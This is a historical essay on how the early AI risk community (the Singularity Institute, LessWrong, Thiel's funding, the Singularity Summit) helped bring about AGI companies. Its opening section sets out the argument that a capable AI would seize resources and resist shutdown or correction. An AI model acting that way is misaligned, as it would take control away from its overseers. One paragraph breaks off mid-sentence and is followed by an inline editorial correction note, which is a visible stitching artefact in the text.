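# The early AI risk community's courtship of technologists and billionaires: what it gained and what it cost

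## The people, organisations and ideas involved

Between about 2000 and 2015, a small group of people organised around the fear that someone would build a machine more capable than any human and lose control of it. The group consisted mainly of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit; a research institute at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom; and the readers of LessWrong, an online forum. Its members worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They thought AGI might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

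The early AI risk community also helped the first companies dedicated to AGI find founders, money and staff. The founders of DeepMind, a London company that started in 2010, reached an early investor through the Singularity Institute's conference. In 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI and gave the danger of AGI as one of their reasons. The community helped bring the technology it feared closer, though participants and critics still disagree about how much.

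### The core argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught American writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute, set out the core of the argument that AI is dangerous in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, one of a series of autobiographical essays from 2008. He treats intelligence as a process that confines the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes. An intelligent system takes in information through sensors and uses a model of the world to predict the likely outcomes of each available action. It then takes the action with the highest expected score under its utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Nothing in this design limits which utility function the builders choose. A very capable system will steer towards whatever the function rewards, whether or not the builders meant to reward it, and it need not be malicious or conscious to do so.

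The community's stock example is a machine whose objective function counts paperclips. More steel, energy and computing power would let it make more of them, and it could make none once its operators shut it down. Much the same holds for almost any other goal, so the system would end up competing with people for resources and resisting correction, although nobody gave it either aim.

That matters only if the system can win the competition. To argue that it could, the community relied on an idea of the British mathematician I. J. Good. As Yudkowsky restates it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter one, which could build a smarter one still, until machines far exceed human intelligence. AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field is usually called superintelligence. If this process takes days, nobody has time to notice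 a badly chosen goal and fix it. The builders would have to get the goal right beforehand, and no one knew how to write down what humans value in a form that a machine could follow. Yudkowsky called this the problem of Friendly AI. Researchers now speak of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

The case rested on reasoning rather than experiments, because in 2000 no system came near the abilities in question. Critics attacked different parts of it. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky online in late 2008, doubted that one machine would suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that powerful AI might be a tool that answers questions and has no plans of its own. Others supposed that a mind clever enough to take over the world would also be wise enough not to,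 as Yudkowsky himself had once believed.

The dispute with Hanson bears most directly on who should build AGI. If a single project could leap ahead, the character of its builder would decide almost everything, and people worried about AI would have reason to want a friend to build it first. A friendly first mover gains much less if progress spreads across many firms.

### From mailing lists to an institute

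The idea of runaway machine intelligence reached most of the community through science fiction writers and email. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity. The word later took on other meanings, many of them about exponential graphs, but Yudkowsky, in *Re: What is the singularity?*, insisted on the narrow one, in which the word meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of human predictions.

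Much of the early discussion took place on the Extropians list, an email list for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) records a September 1998 debate there over Vinge's thesis, in which Vinge himself took part. The cryptographer Hal Finney opened by asking whether humans could understand their successors at all. Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen that month, joined in. In February 2000 he started his own list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on his scale of how startling an idea about the future is.

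The tone on these lists was more impatient than fearful. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) to several of them. The long document listed the technologies and money needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to do the work. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel), according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins supplied the starting money. The following April, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians that the Institute could take tax-deductible donations by cheque or PayPal, and that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon".

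In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says that his strategy up to 2000 was to get a superintelligence, "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", by every method at once. He thought this was safe because he believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was morally right and do it. If life turned out to have no meaning, he reasoned, no choice would matter, so building the machine could not be a mistake in either case.

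The first flaw Yudkowsky noticed in his project seemed minor. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls wondering in 2000 whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Such people would have a motive to oppose his project and back a rival that respected their wish. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the work and whom Yudkowsky felt he ought not to deceive about it. So Yudkowsky began to ask how to write a fallback morality into a machine, and found that doing so would take real technical work. By his account, a patron's presumed wishes thus helped turn the Institute towards safety, long before people worried that patrons might push it the other way.

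His change of mind came in stages. Within a year of the founding he had published Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*|

*(Correction: the unfinished paragraph directly above contains a broken source marker. Delete it; the next paragraph replaces it.)*

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. In June 2001, within a year of the founding, his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design of a reliably benevolent AI. But he still regarded this as insurance, and he still meant to start coding as soon as the money arrived. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates the full reversal to late 2002, when he concluded that his old design would have killed everyone if it had worked, and that he had to stop and say he was not ready to build anything. He wrote these accounts about six years after the events and admits he is unsure of their order. The 2001 document confirms the first stage, but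 the evidence for the second depends on his memory.

The Institute's public language changed more slowly. In April 2004 the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) quoted the Institute's description of itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The Institute also kept its aim of building AGI, although its leaders had changed their view of how to do it. Its mission statement for 2007, in the chronology by Timelines, was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, and in 2008 a grant from the Institute helped to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project under the researcher Ben Goertzel.

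Readers could accept the danger and still reach the opposite conclusion about what to do. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, a researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety problem to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so a project that prioritised safety would probably not finish first. Another commenter answered that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, and this disagreement shaped much of the later history.

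### Oxford, LessWrong and effective altruism

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It gave the study of existential risk a base at a university, which the Singularity Institute lacked. The two groups worked together from the start. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

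LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily about reasoning and its failures, and in February 2009 he used those posts to seed the new forum. The people who gathered around it became known as rationalists. Most of what they discussed had no direct connection with AI, but in its review of 2009 the Institute (SIAI) called the forum "a key venue for SIAI recruitment".

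Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, took shape around 2010 and shared many readers with LessWrong. Through those readers, the Institute came into contact with GiveWell, whose recommendations many effective altruists followed. GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010) reports that several people had asked for a view on donating to the Institute, and that the writer's knowledge of it came from the two blogs and a talk with its president. Karnofsky's May 2012 essay explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He later changed his mind about the danger while leading Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025.

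These circles were small. When Karnofsky discussed the Institute by phone in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype and one of its donors, a young scientist named Dario Amodei was also on the call. Ten years later Amodei co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

### Four audiences

The early AI risk community had an alarming argument and little money, so it had to decide whom to persuade. It had four possible audiences, each of which could offer something different.

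Wealthy donors and founders could give money immediately and start or steer companies. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The major donors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* include several people who made fortunes in cryptocurrency, as well as Tallinn and the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel. The Singularity Institute also advertised its standing with such people, quoting the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the "tremendous currency" of Singularity ideas in Silicon Valley.

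People recruited online offered their time and skills. In 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that he needed "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the Singularity Institute's bulletin for supporters, listed volunteer openings and recent donors. Recruits sometimes became donors. Several of MIRI's larger contributors first met its ideas in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky serialised online from 2010.

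Academic machine learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, could test the community's argument, lend it authority and change how their field trained its students. The community had some recognition in the field by December 2009, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in the third edition of their standard textbook.

The general public could bring about regulation by voting. The Institute published blogs and videos and held open conferences, but in April 2013 it announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematical research.

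The four groups overlap. Legg, for example, was a researcher, a blog commenter and a founder. But the groups differed in what they could do once they believed the argument, and founders could build the AI it was about, which the others mostly could not.

### Counterfactual judgements

The claim that the community helped to create an AGI company implies that something would have gone differently without it. Philosophers call such a claim counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

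If, to use invented numbers, a start-up had a 60 per cent chance of finding equivalent money unaided, and an introduction to an investor raised that to 95 per cent, the introduction added 35 percentage points. It helped the company but was not solely responsible for its existence. The introduction may also have affected timing. If the investor would otherwise have appeared a year later, it brought the money a year sooner, which matters if safety research needed that year.

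Two complications recur. Several causes may each have been enough alone, so removing any one would not change the outcome, though removing all of them would. Someone who excuses each contribution because another person would have made it can then excuse all of them, and many of the community's critics reject that excuse on ethical grounds, even if it is factually correct. The choice of comparison also matters. The same strategy can look good compared with staying silent and poor compared with spending those years courting professors.

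The evidence consists of letters, grant records, dated posts and the memories of people with reputations to protect. It supports only estimates, some stronger than others, because nobody can rerun those years.

### Timeline, 2000 to 2016

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | Yudkowsky opens the SL4 mailing list |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
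| June 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI* |
| Late 2002 | Yudkowsky abandons his plan to build AGI as fast as possible |
| 2005 | The Singularity Institute moves from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area; Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2006 | Thiel joins the Institute's board of advisors; the first Singularity Summit takes place at Stanford |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong |
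| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky explains why GiveWell will not recommend the Institute |
| January 2013 | The Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2014 | Google buys DeepMind; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy makes its first grant for AI safety; Musk, Altman and others launch OpenAI |
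| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes its first grant to MIRI, of $500,000 |

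## Why the early community looked to technologists and donors

The Singularity Institute's leaders wrote down how they planned to raise money and find gifted researchers. They wrote much less about influencing the heads of technology companies, and what they did write suggests that they did not expect to. They sought donors and mathematicians deliberately, but their influence on founders seems to have developed without a plan.

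The fullest statement of the strategy is the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). In the opening letter, Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, called the organization a "networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors", but entrepreneurs and investors hardly appear in the numbered actions that follow. The Institute planned to find corporate sponsors for its conference, the Singularity Summit, to write to its donors more regularly and to apply for grants. The plan treats wealthy people as a source of money, and none of its actions is about persuading a company to build AI more safely or not to build it.

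The Institute planned to find talent by visiting universities, asking professors to draw students' attention to key ideas, and looking for candidates at programming contests and the Mathematical Olympiad. With a sustained $500,000 increase in fundraising, it would hire two more full-time researchers, offer large prizes for solving important problems and run a two-week summer programme for exceptional young mathematicians and programmers. It also wanted lines of credit, because it regularly ran short of cash when paying staff and renting halls. An organisation that small could hardly have run a national campaign, even if its leaders had wanted one.

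### The plan to build safe AI with a small team

The narrow search made sense to people who expected a small group to build the first safe AI. In early 2000 Yudkowsky wanted an open-source project and a new AI industry. In a note he added after the Institute's founding, he wrote that the industry might be unnecessary and that a private research team would design the "seed AI", a first system able to improve itself. In a video from 2011 or earlier, he still explained that the Institute exists because somebody has to build a Friendly AI, and "'Someone' is us." A commenter quotes the video under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

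Yudkowsky gave a general argument for relying on a single capable group in his 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. Some need everybody, so one defector can ruin them. Others need a majority of voters, legislators or countries, which means decades of building a movement that may well fail. A local strategy needs only one group with enough will, talent and money for a particular task. He thought local strategies were ordinarily the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than changing world politics.

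By that reasoning, one large donor is more useful than many sympathetic voters. This is true only if a single project can get far ahead of the others, which Hanson doubted. Otherwise, somebody has to persuade or regulate the other developers.

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute, gave a different reason for keeping the team small, arguing that a main purpose of such a team was to have people who could abandon a design when they could not show that it was safe. Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, quoted this in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) and doubted that any team could meet the standard. He pointed out that philosophers have reached general agreement on almost none of their major problems, and that the designers of a Friendly AI would have to fix answers to several of them, perhaps permanently. He worried less that Yudkowsky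 would fail to find answers than that he would find wrong ones and believe them. Yudkowsky replied that hard philosophical problems should have answers that fit on a page or less once the confusion is gone.

In 2025 Dai added a comparison with cryptography, where researchers publish proofs that their protocols are secure and others have reasons to look for mistakes, yet some of these protocols have turned out to be insecure years after they were adopted. A small team working in a hurry and in secret would get much less checking on a much less understood problem. This is a strong objection to relying on the team's judgement, and it holds even if the technical side of alignment proves easy.

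People close to the Institute disagree about how firm the plan was. In a reply to the question *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), a MIRI representative defined success as "actually constructing an FAI", or Friendly AI, and said it would be very dangerous for MIRI not to be trying. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, was more cautious. He wrote in June 2013 that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or "a functional equivalent", building the AI. He and Yudkowsky had compromised on new bylaws under which MIRI would build such a system only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary. These passages come from an AI-compiled chronology that Dai posted under his essay, which also quotes the remark about a functional equivalent.

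Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected when Dai first described the plan as MIRI building an AI "to take over the world". He had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade and had understood their main aim differently. He also pointed to a passage in the 2008 chapter where Yudkowsky admits that enhancing human intelligence might prove easier and safer than Friendly AI, in which case he might "switch jobs". Dai changed his wording to a "world-altering" AI. Habryka's memories mostly begin after 2013, so they are little evidence about the period in dispute. The early documents leave little doubt that Yudkowsky meant to build the system, but they do not show that everyone at the Institute did.

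The small-team plan explains why the Institute wanted a few brilliant people and some money, but it does not explain an effort to win over founders. In an October 2013 conversation with Holden Karnofsky and others, quoted in the chronology under Dai's essay, Yudkowsky said he had never put much hope in approaching some unrelated AGI project decades later with a set of results. He wanted to gather a community that would do research itself rather than influence others. But he allowed that the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", and that another project might do it if its leaders showed a reasonable level of concern.

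### Money close at hand

The Institute also turned to technologists because it already knew them. The Extropians list leaned libertarian and attracted programmers, and several of the people who took the Singularity seriously before 2005 had made money from software or the internet, including the Atkinses, who were internet entrepreneurs. A donor who had spent years on the same mailing lists already knew the idea of runaway machine intelligence, whereas an ordinary foundation officer would have had to learn it from scratch.

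Familiarity explains the early donations better than it explains the later strategy. By 2011 the Singularity Institute was trying to diversify its funding, which fits poorly with the idea that it had set out to depend on billionaires. It described the readers of LessWrong and their wider circle as a "critical source of funding and talent", and it planned to approach groups interested in effective philanthropy, humanism and critical thinking. It also hoped to apply for grants from funders who had supported work on the safety of nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

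The Summit brought in money as well as attention. A reader commenting on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* asked why the Institute would hand its rationality training to another organisation to concentrate on research, yet keep the conference. The Institute probably wanted to keep it because, according to the plan, the Summit was starting to make a profit and sometimes brought new researchers to the subject. The Institute had financial reasons to hold an event that technologists wanted to attend, whether or not it hoped to change what they built.

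### Professors and publicity

Most machine learning researchers thought AGI was an eccentric subject, so universities were an unpromising place to look for allies. The Institute still published papers, partly because, it said, more credibility would help it raise funds and attract collaborators. It also wanted to work with professors who taught suitable students, and would have welcomed tenured academics on sabbatical if it had found more money.

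The Institute was partly responsible for this distance. When Dai asked in the 2013 discussion why Yudkowsky trusted his own answers where generations of philosophers had failed, Yudkowsky said that philosophers who could not agree about free will seemed like "entirely different sorts of creatures" to him. He did not think their failures were much evidence about his own chances. That view gave him little reason to spend years seeking the profession's approval.

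The Institute's view of the technology gave it another reason to keep its distance from machine learning. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, a participant guessed that the quickest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that a team that put safety first would build something very different from the ground up. If so, converting machine learning researchers would mean asking them to give up the methods they had built their careers on. In the same conversation, Muehlhauser said he had turned from strategy to technical research because, he argued, technical problems attract the very smartest people and nobody else was going to work on these ones.

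Even so, the early AI risk community always had some ties to universities. Bostrom was at Oxford, and Hanson taught at George Mason University. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in person in 2011 and later published their whole debate as a book. The Institute also discussed its strategy publicly. In a series of posts, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), Muehlhauser said the main reason to do so was to draw on a wide range of expertise.

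The Institute was wary of mass publicity, though there is less evidence about why. Its 2011 plan called for "targeted" media work, such as appearances on the American broadcaster National Public Radio and the technology site Gizmodo. Two years later it cut back on outreach to concentrate on mathematics. That decision shows how its leaders wanted to use a small staff, but does not by itself show that they feared the public would garble the message.

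In 2004, Dai told the Institute that it might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and preparing ways to increase human intelligence. His proposal would have required a larger audience, since a warning only helps if it reaches people who can act on it. Yudkowsky did warn people, but the Institute's central aim was still to build a safe AI itself.

The worry that attention to AI might speed up a race is clearer in the arguments between the Institute's supporters and critics than in its plans. In the 2013 discussion, one participant said he would tentatively support an activity that brought forward both serious safety work and powerful AI if it moved safety work forward by twice as much as AI. He thought a ratio of ten to one would make it clearly worthwhile. He had once thought a ratio of 1.1 was enough, until Shulman persuaded him to raise it. Dai doubted that the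 extra safety work would help much, because developers who cared less about safety would deploy each new capability while the careful ones were still learning to control it.

A useful test for any choice of audience is how much safety work a warning prompts relative to how much it speeds up AI development. Founders do badly on this test if many of them respond to a warning by starting an AI company, which voters cannot do. But the same founder may also fund safety research that nobody else would. In 2013 nobody had measured either effect, so people debating the choice were comparing guesses.

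In his comments on Dai's 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes the decision to try to build Friendly AI from the decision to tell people loudly that superintelligence mattered. He doubts that the first did much to hurry rival developers, who probably expected MIRI to fail. The second is more likely to have shortened the time before AGI, although it also helped to create the field of alignment. Byrnes is inclined to defend it because he thinks people whose lives are at risk should hear about it.

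### Ngo's account of the focus on elites

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to do things that increase its power, such as raising money and gaining influence in governments and companies, and he stressed that this did not make its members selfish or their strategies wrong. He gave three reasons why it focused on elites more than most movements do: it was newer than movements such as environmentalism, the risks it worried about were more abstract, and the habits and contacts of its first members shaped what came later (a founder effect).

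The founder effect fits the early record best. The first members came from futurist mailing lists, and one of the first donors was also a co-founder. The danger was abstract, which helps explain why the argument appealed to people who enjoyed long chains of reasoning. But such people were not always powerful, and the more than 100,000 people who visited LessWrong each month in 2011 were hardly an elite in Ngo's sense. Newness explains why the community was small, but a new movement can still appeal to the public. Ngo gives these reasons in a single sentence, and he is describing a community that by 2024 had far more money and political access than the Singularity Institute ever had.

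Two other traits on Ngo's list relate more closely to the small-team plan. He thinks the community cares unusually strongly about consequences and feels unusual urgency and responsibility, since many members expect the rest of the world to act too late. Someone who believes this will see power as an obvious means to a good end. Ngo warned that outsiders cannot easily tell this motive from ordinary ambition and will resist both. His examples of such resistance included criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He advised people to inform the public, help make institutions more legitimate, and stop thinking it was their job to ensure a good outcome. A later reviewer of the post thought this advice underestimated how quickly any prominent issue becomes partisan in American politics.

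Ngo returned to the question in 2026 and was less sure of the motive. He wrote that he had not been present enough in the community at the time to know how explicitly people had reasoned about outreach to prestigious figures. He supposed they had at least an unspoken theory that anyone who could build an impressive company must be competent and would make a good ally. He added that Bostrom's book and the later conferences were not necessarily aimed at Silicon Valley, but that its leaders were the main prominent people who took the ideas seriously enough to act on them.

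Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel is the hardest case to fit to any stated plan. He hoped that a small, careful team would build the first AGI, yet he helped another company with the same goal find an investor. He may have thought that DeepMind was the kind of concerned project he would later describe to Karnofsky, particularly since Legg had read and argued about Yudkowsky's work. But Dai searched online for Yudkowsky's reasons and could not find them.

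## The Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel's support

Yudkowsky met Peter Thiel in 2005, at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal, ran a hedge fund and had recently become the first outside investor in Facebook. He soon became the best-known donor to the Singularity Institute, which had just moved to the San Francisco Bay Area.

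The record of Thiel's first gifts is incomplete. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, in a passage reprinted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer*, dates the start of his funding to 2005. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a page on a website for longevity enthusiasts, reports that he offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations in February 2006 and to provide half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007.

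The total is better documented. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists the Thiel Foundation's giving as $1,627,000, roughly three times the fundraising increase the Institute hoped for in its 2011 plan. MIRI now classes the foundation as a past donor, meaning it has given less than $500 in the last five years. In 2018 a magazine had already reported a figure of $1.6 million, so Thiel probably stopped giving before then.

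### The conference

Under Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009, the Institute started the Singularity Summit in partnership with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had just become a bestseller. Kurzweil predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence by 2029 and looked forward to brain implants that would extend people's memories. He used the word "Singularity" for the result of steady exponential progress, whereas Yudkowsky, who had fewer readers, was concerned with Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and spoke about it at the first Summit. The difference mattered enough to Yudkowsky that he gave a talk at the 2007 Summit on three schools of thought about the word.

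The first Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006. The event stayed in the Bay Area until 2008, then alternated between there and New York. According to MIRI's page on the Summit, it came to attract more than 800 people a year, with about 25 speakers over two days. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers 2009), a *Forbes* report, describes the October 2009 meeting at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan, where a weekend ticket cost $498. If 800 people had paid that, the Institute would have taken in about $400,000, four times Thiel's first matching offer, though speakers and guests presumably paid less and the Institute had to pay for the hall.

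Two hedge fund managers in the audience told Myers over lunch that they had flown in from London because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments. Thiel also called the Singularity the most important economic, political and technological question, and he linked it to the financial crisis. Credit is a claim on future growth, he argued, so a severe credit crisis means that lenders expected more growth than technology delivered. On this view, the world's problem was that technology was advancing too slowly.

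Thiel also helped people make connections in private. The founders of DeepMind met him in 2010 at one of the gatherings he held at his house. The same year he gave a fundraising dinner where the Institute and other futurist non-profits met wealthy guests. The Institute, then working out of a few rooms, could not have assembled those guests itself.

### What the speakers talked about

The speakers included well-known AI researchers, such as Peter Norvig of Google, Sebastian Thrun, who built self-driving cars, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They also included people who hoped to defeat ageing, such as Aubrey de Grey, and inventors such as Stephen Wolfram. The organisers invited doubters too. The environmentalist Bill McKibben spoke at the first Summit, the science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a talk in 2012 on AI and "the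 barrier of meaning".

Few of the speakers talked about the danger behind the Institute's mission. MIRI lists 148 talks, panels and introductions across the seven Summits, and only about nine have titles that mention peril, steering advanced AI or making it friendly.

| Year | Place | Items MIRI lists | Titles on AI's dangers or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | 15 | 1 |
| 2007 | Bay Area | 25 | 2 |
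| 2008 | Bay Area | 15 | 0 |
| 2009 | New York | 31 | 3 |
| 2010 | Bay Area | 21 | 1 |
| 2011 | New York | 24 | 1 |
| 2012 | Bay Area | 17 | 1 |

Titles are only a rough guide to which talks covered the danger. Stephen Omohundro's 2007 talk on "the nature of self-improving artificial intelligence" had a neutral title, but he is known for arguing that such systems would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. Counting every doubtful title roughly doubles the share, to about one in eight. Speakers could also raise the danger without mentioning it in a title. Vassar, the Institute's president, told Myers that people after the Singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are now.

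The audience seems to have preferred the hopeful material. Myers reports wild applause for Kurzweil, and the crowd's favourite was a talk on robotic cars, with videos. A critical writer for *The New Atlantis*, an American journal about technology and society, watched Thiel, Yudkowsky and de Grey share a panel at the same meeting. Asked when he had decided to change the world, Thiel said that once he learned about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him not to. The writer found the audience uncomfortable with Yudkowsky and thought Thiel by far the most charming person on stage.

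The Summit could persuade a listener that AGI was possible and important without persuading them that it was dangerous. Nobody surveyed the audience, so we can only guess how many left with each belief. The conference made the subject respectable among some investors several years before most computer scientists would discuss it. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. Norvig and Brooks had accepted invitations to speak, but this did little to change what researchers like Rabkin talked about at work.

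### Jaan Tallinn becomes a donor

Tallinn, who helped build Skype, came to the Institute through Yudkowsky's writing. According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* in *Popular Science*, he had sold his shares after eBay bought the company and was looking for something to do when he came across Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* in 2007. He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's articles and posts, more than a thousand of them, sort them by date and format them for his iPhone. He spent most of a year reading them.

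Tallinn then emailed Yudkowsky, introducing himself as one of Skype's founding engineers and offering to help. They talked for four hours at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, near San Francisco. Yudkowsky remembers him as one of the rare people who understood the details. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the Institute a cheque for $5,000. He had given it more than $600,000 by 2018, and MIRI now puts his total, including matching funds, at $1,631,447, almost exactly what Thiel gave.

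Yudkowsky was a teenager who wanted the Singularity as soon as possible when he wrote the essay that first caught Tallinn's attention. But Tallinn read the work in order, so he also saw Yudkowsky change his mind. He was already convinced of the danger when he arrived at the café, and had not needed a conference to persuade him.

Tallinn still thought the Summit was useful. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of their phone call and emails about the Institute, he said the Summit gave people a place to discuss and spread these ideas. He thought the Institute's greatest contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill everyone in the double digits, and compared the search for a solution to looking for a cure for one's own terminal disease, so waiting for better conditions made no sense to him.

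Karnofsky pressed Tallinn on whether the Institute's staff could do the work, since he saw few technical credentials or accomplishments among them. Tallinn answered that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch for their intelligence and their grasp of the problem. This was a serious endorsement from a capable engineer, but it rested on conversations with the staff, and he admitted that he knew little of their research. Patrons could recognise talent that universities had missed, but they could also fund it without anyone checking the results.

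Tallinn spoke at the Summits of 2011 and 2012. By then he was one of the people a newcomer might go to hear.

### The Institute sells the Summit

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a training organisation for business leaders and entrepreneurs that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the conference, along with the Singularity Institute's name and web address, singularity.org. It planned to expand the programme to match its own courses, which included energy, nanotechnology and entrepreneurship. The Institute would help to produce some later Summits, but it had to find a new name. The following month it announced that it would be called MIRI, a name it said it had chosen after much discussion and market research (MIRI, 2013).

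Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, explained the sale to supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and that it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers if it could afford to hire them. He called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", and that fund would not pay for daily operations.

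The sale fits the small-team plan, in which the conference was a way to find money and mathematicians. But the Institute also sold its most popular platform to an organisation that existed to teach executives about the opportunities of fast-moving technology. Muehlhauser said in Singularity University's announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. That was true, and the Summit had contributed to the change.

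### Thiel turns against the Institute

Thiel gave his own account in a talk at the Oxford Union. A blog post, *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), transcribes the passage. When he became involved, he said, people thought AI needed care but were mostly hopeful about it, and the Singularity Institute "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology". When he reconnected with people there around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and he compared the group to an "escapist Burning Man camp". He thought they had moved from transhumanism to something "Luddite". He saw this confirmed in an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky, which announced a strategy of "death with dignity" on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve alignment.

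Thiel's chronology is partly wrong. Yudkowsky says he gave up trying to build AGI as fast as possible in late 2002, about three years before he met Thiel, and Bostrom lectured on AI and existential risk at the 2006 Summit, which Thiel helped to introduce. But Thiel had some basis for remembering the Institute as hopeful, because its public language stayed hopeful after Yudkowsky changed his mind, and in 2007 it still aimed to develop AGI. The Institute had planned to build a safe AI itself but later came to doubt that anyone could do so in time, and in 2025 Yudkowsky called for an international treaty to halt the race for superintelligence. A donor who had agreed to fund careful progress could reasonably say that he had not agreed to fund an effort to stop it.

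Thiel's criticism at first concerned the community's temperament as much as its policies. On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*, he likened effective altruists and Bay Area rationalists to Calvinists, who present themselves as rational and pure but privately believe they can never be right about anything. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he thought the effective altruists were "winning the arguments" about AI. *Thiel on AI and racing with China*, a LessWrong post that transcribes part of the interview, presents the remark as a welcome concession. One commenter thought that Thiel was warming to people who feared AI, and that he expected humanity to succeed in shutting the technology down.

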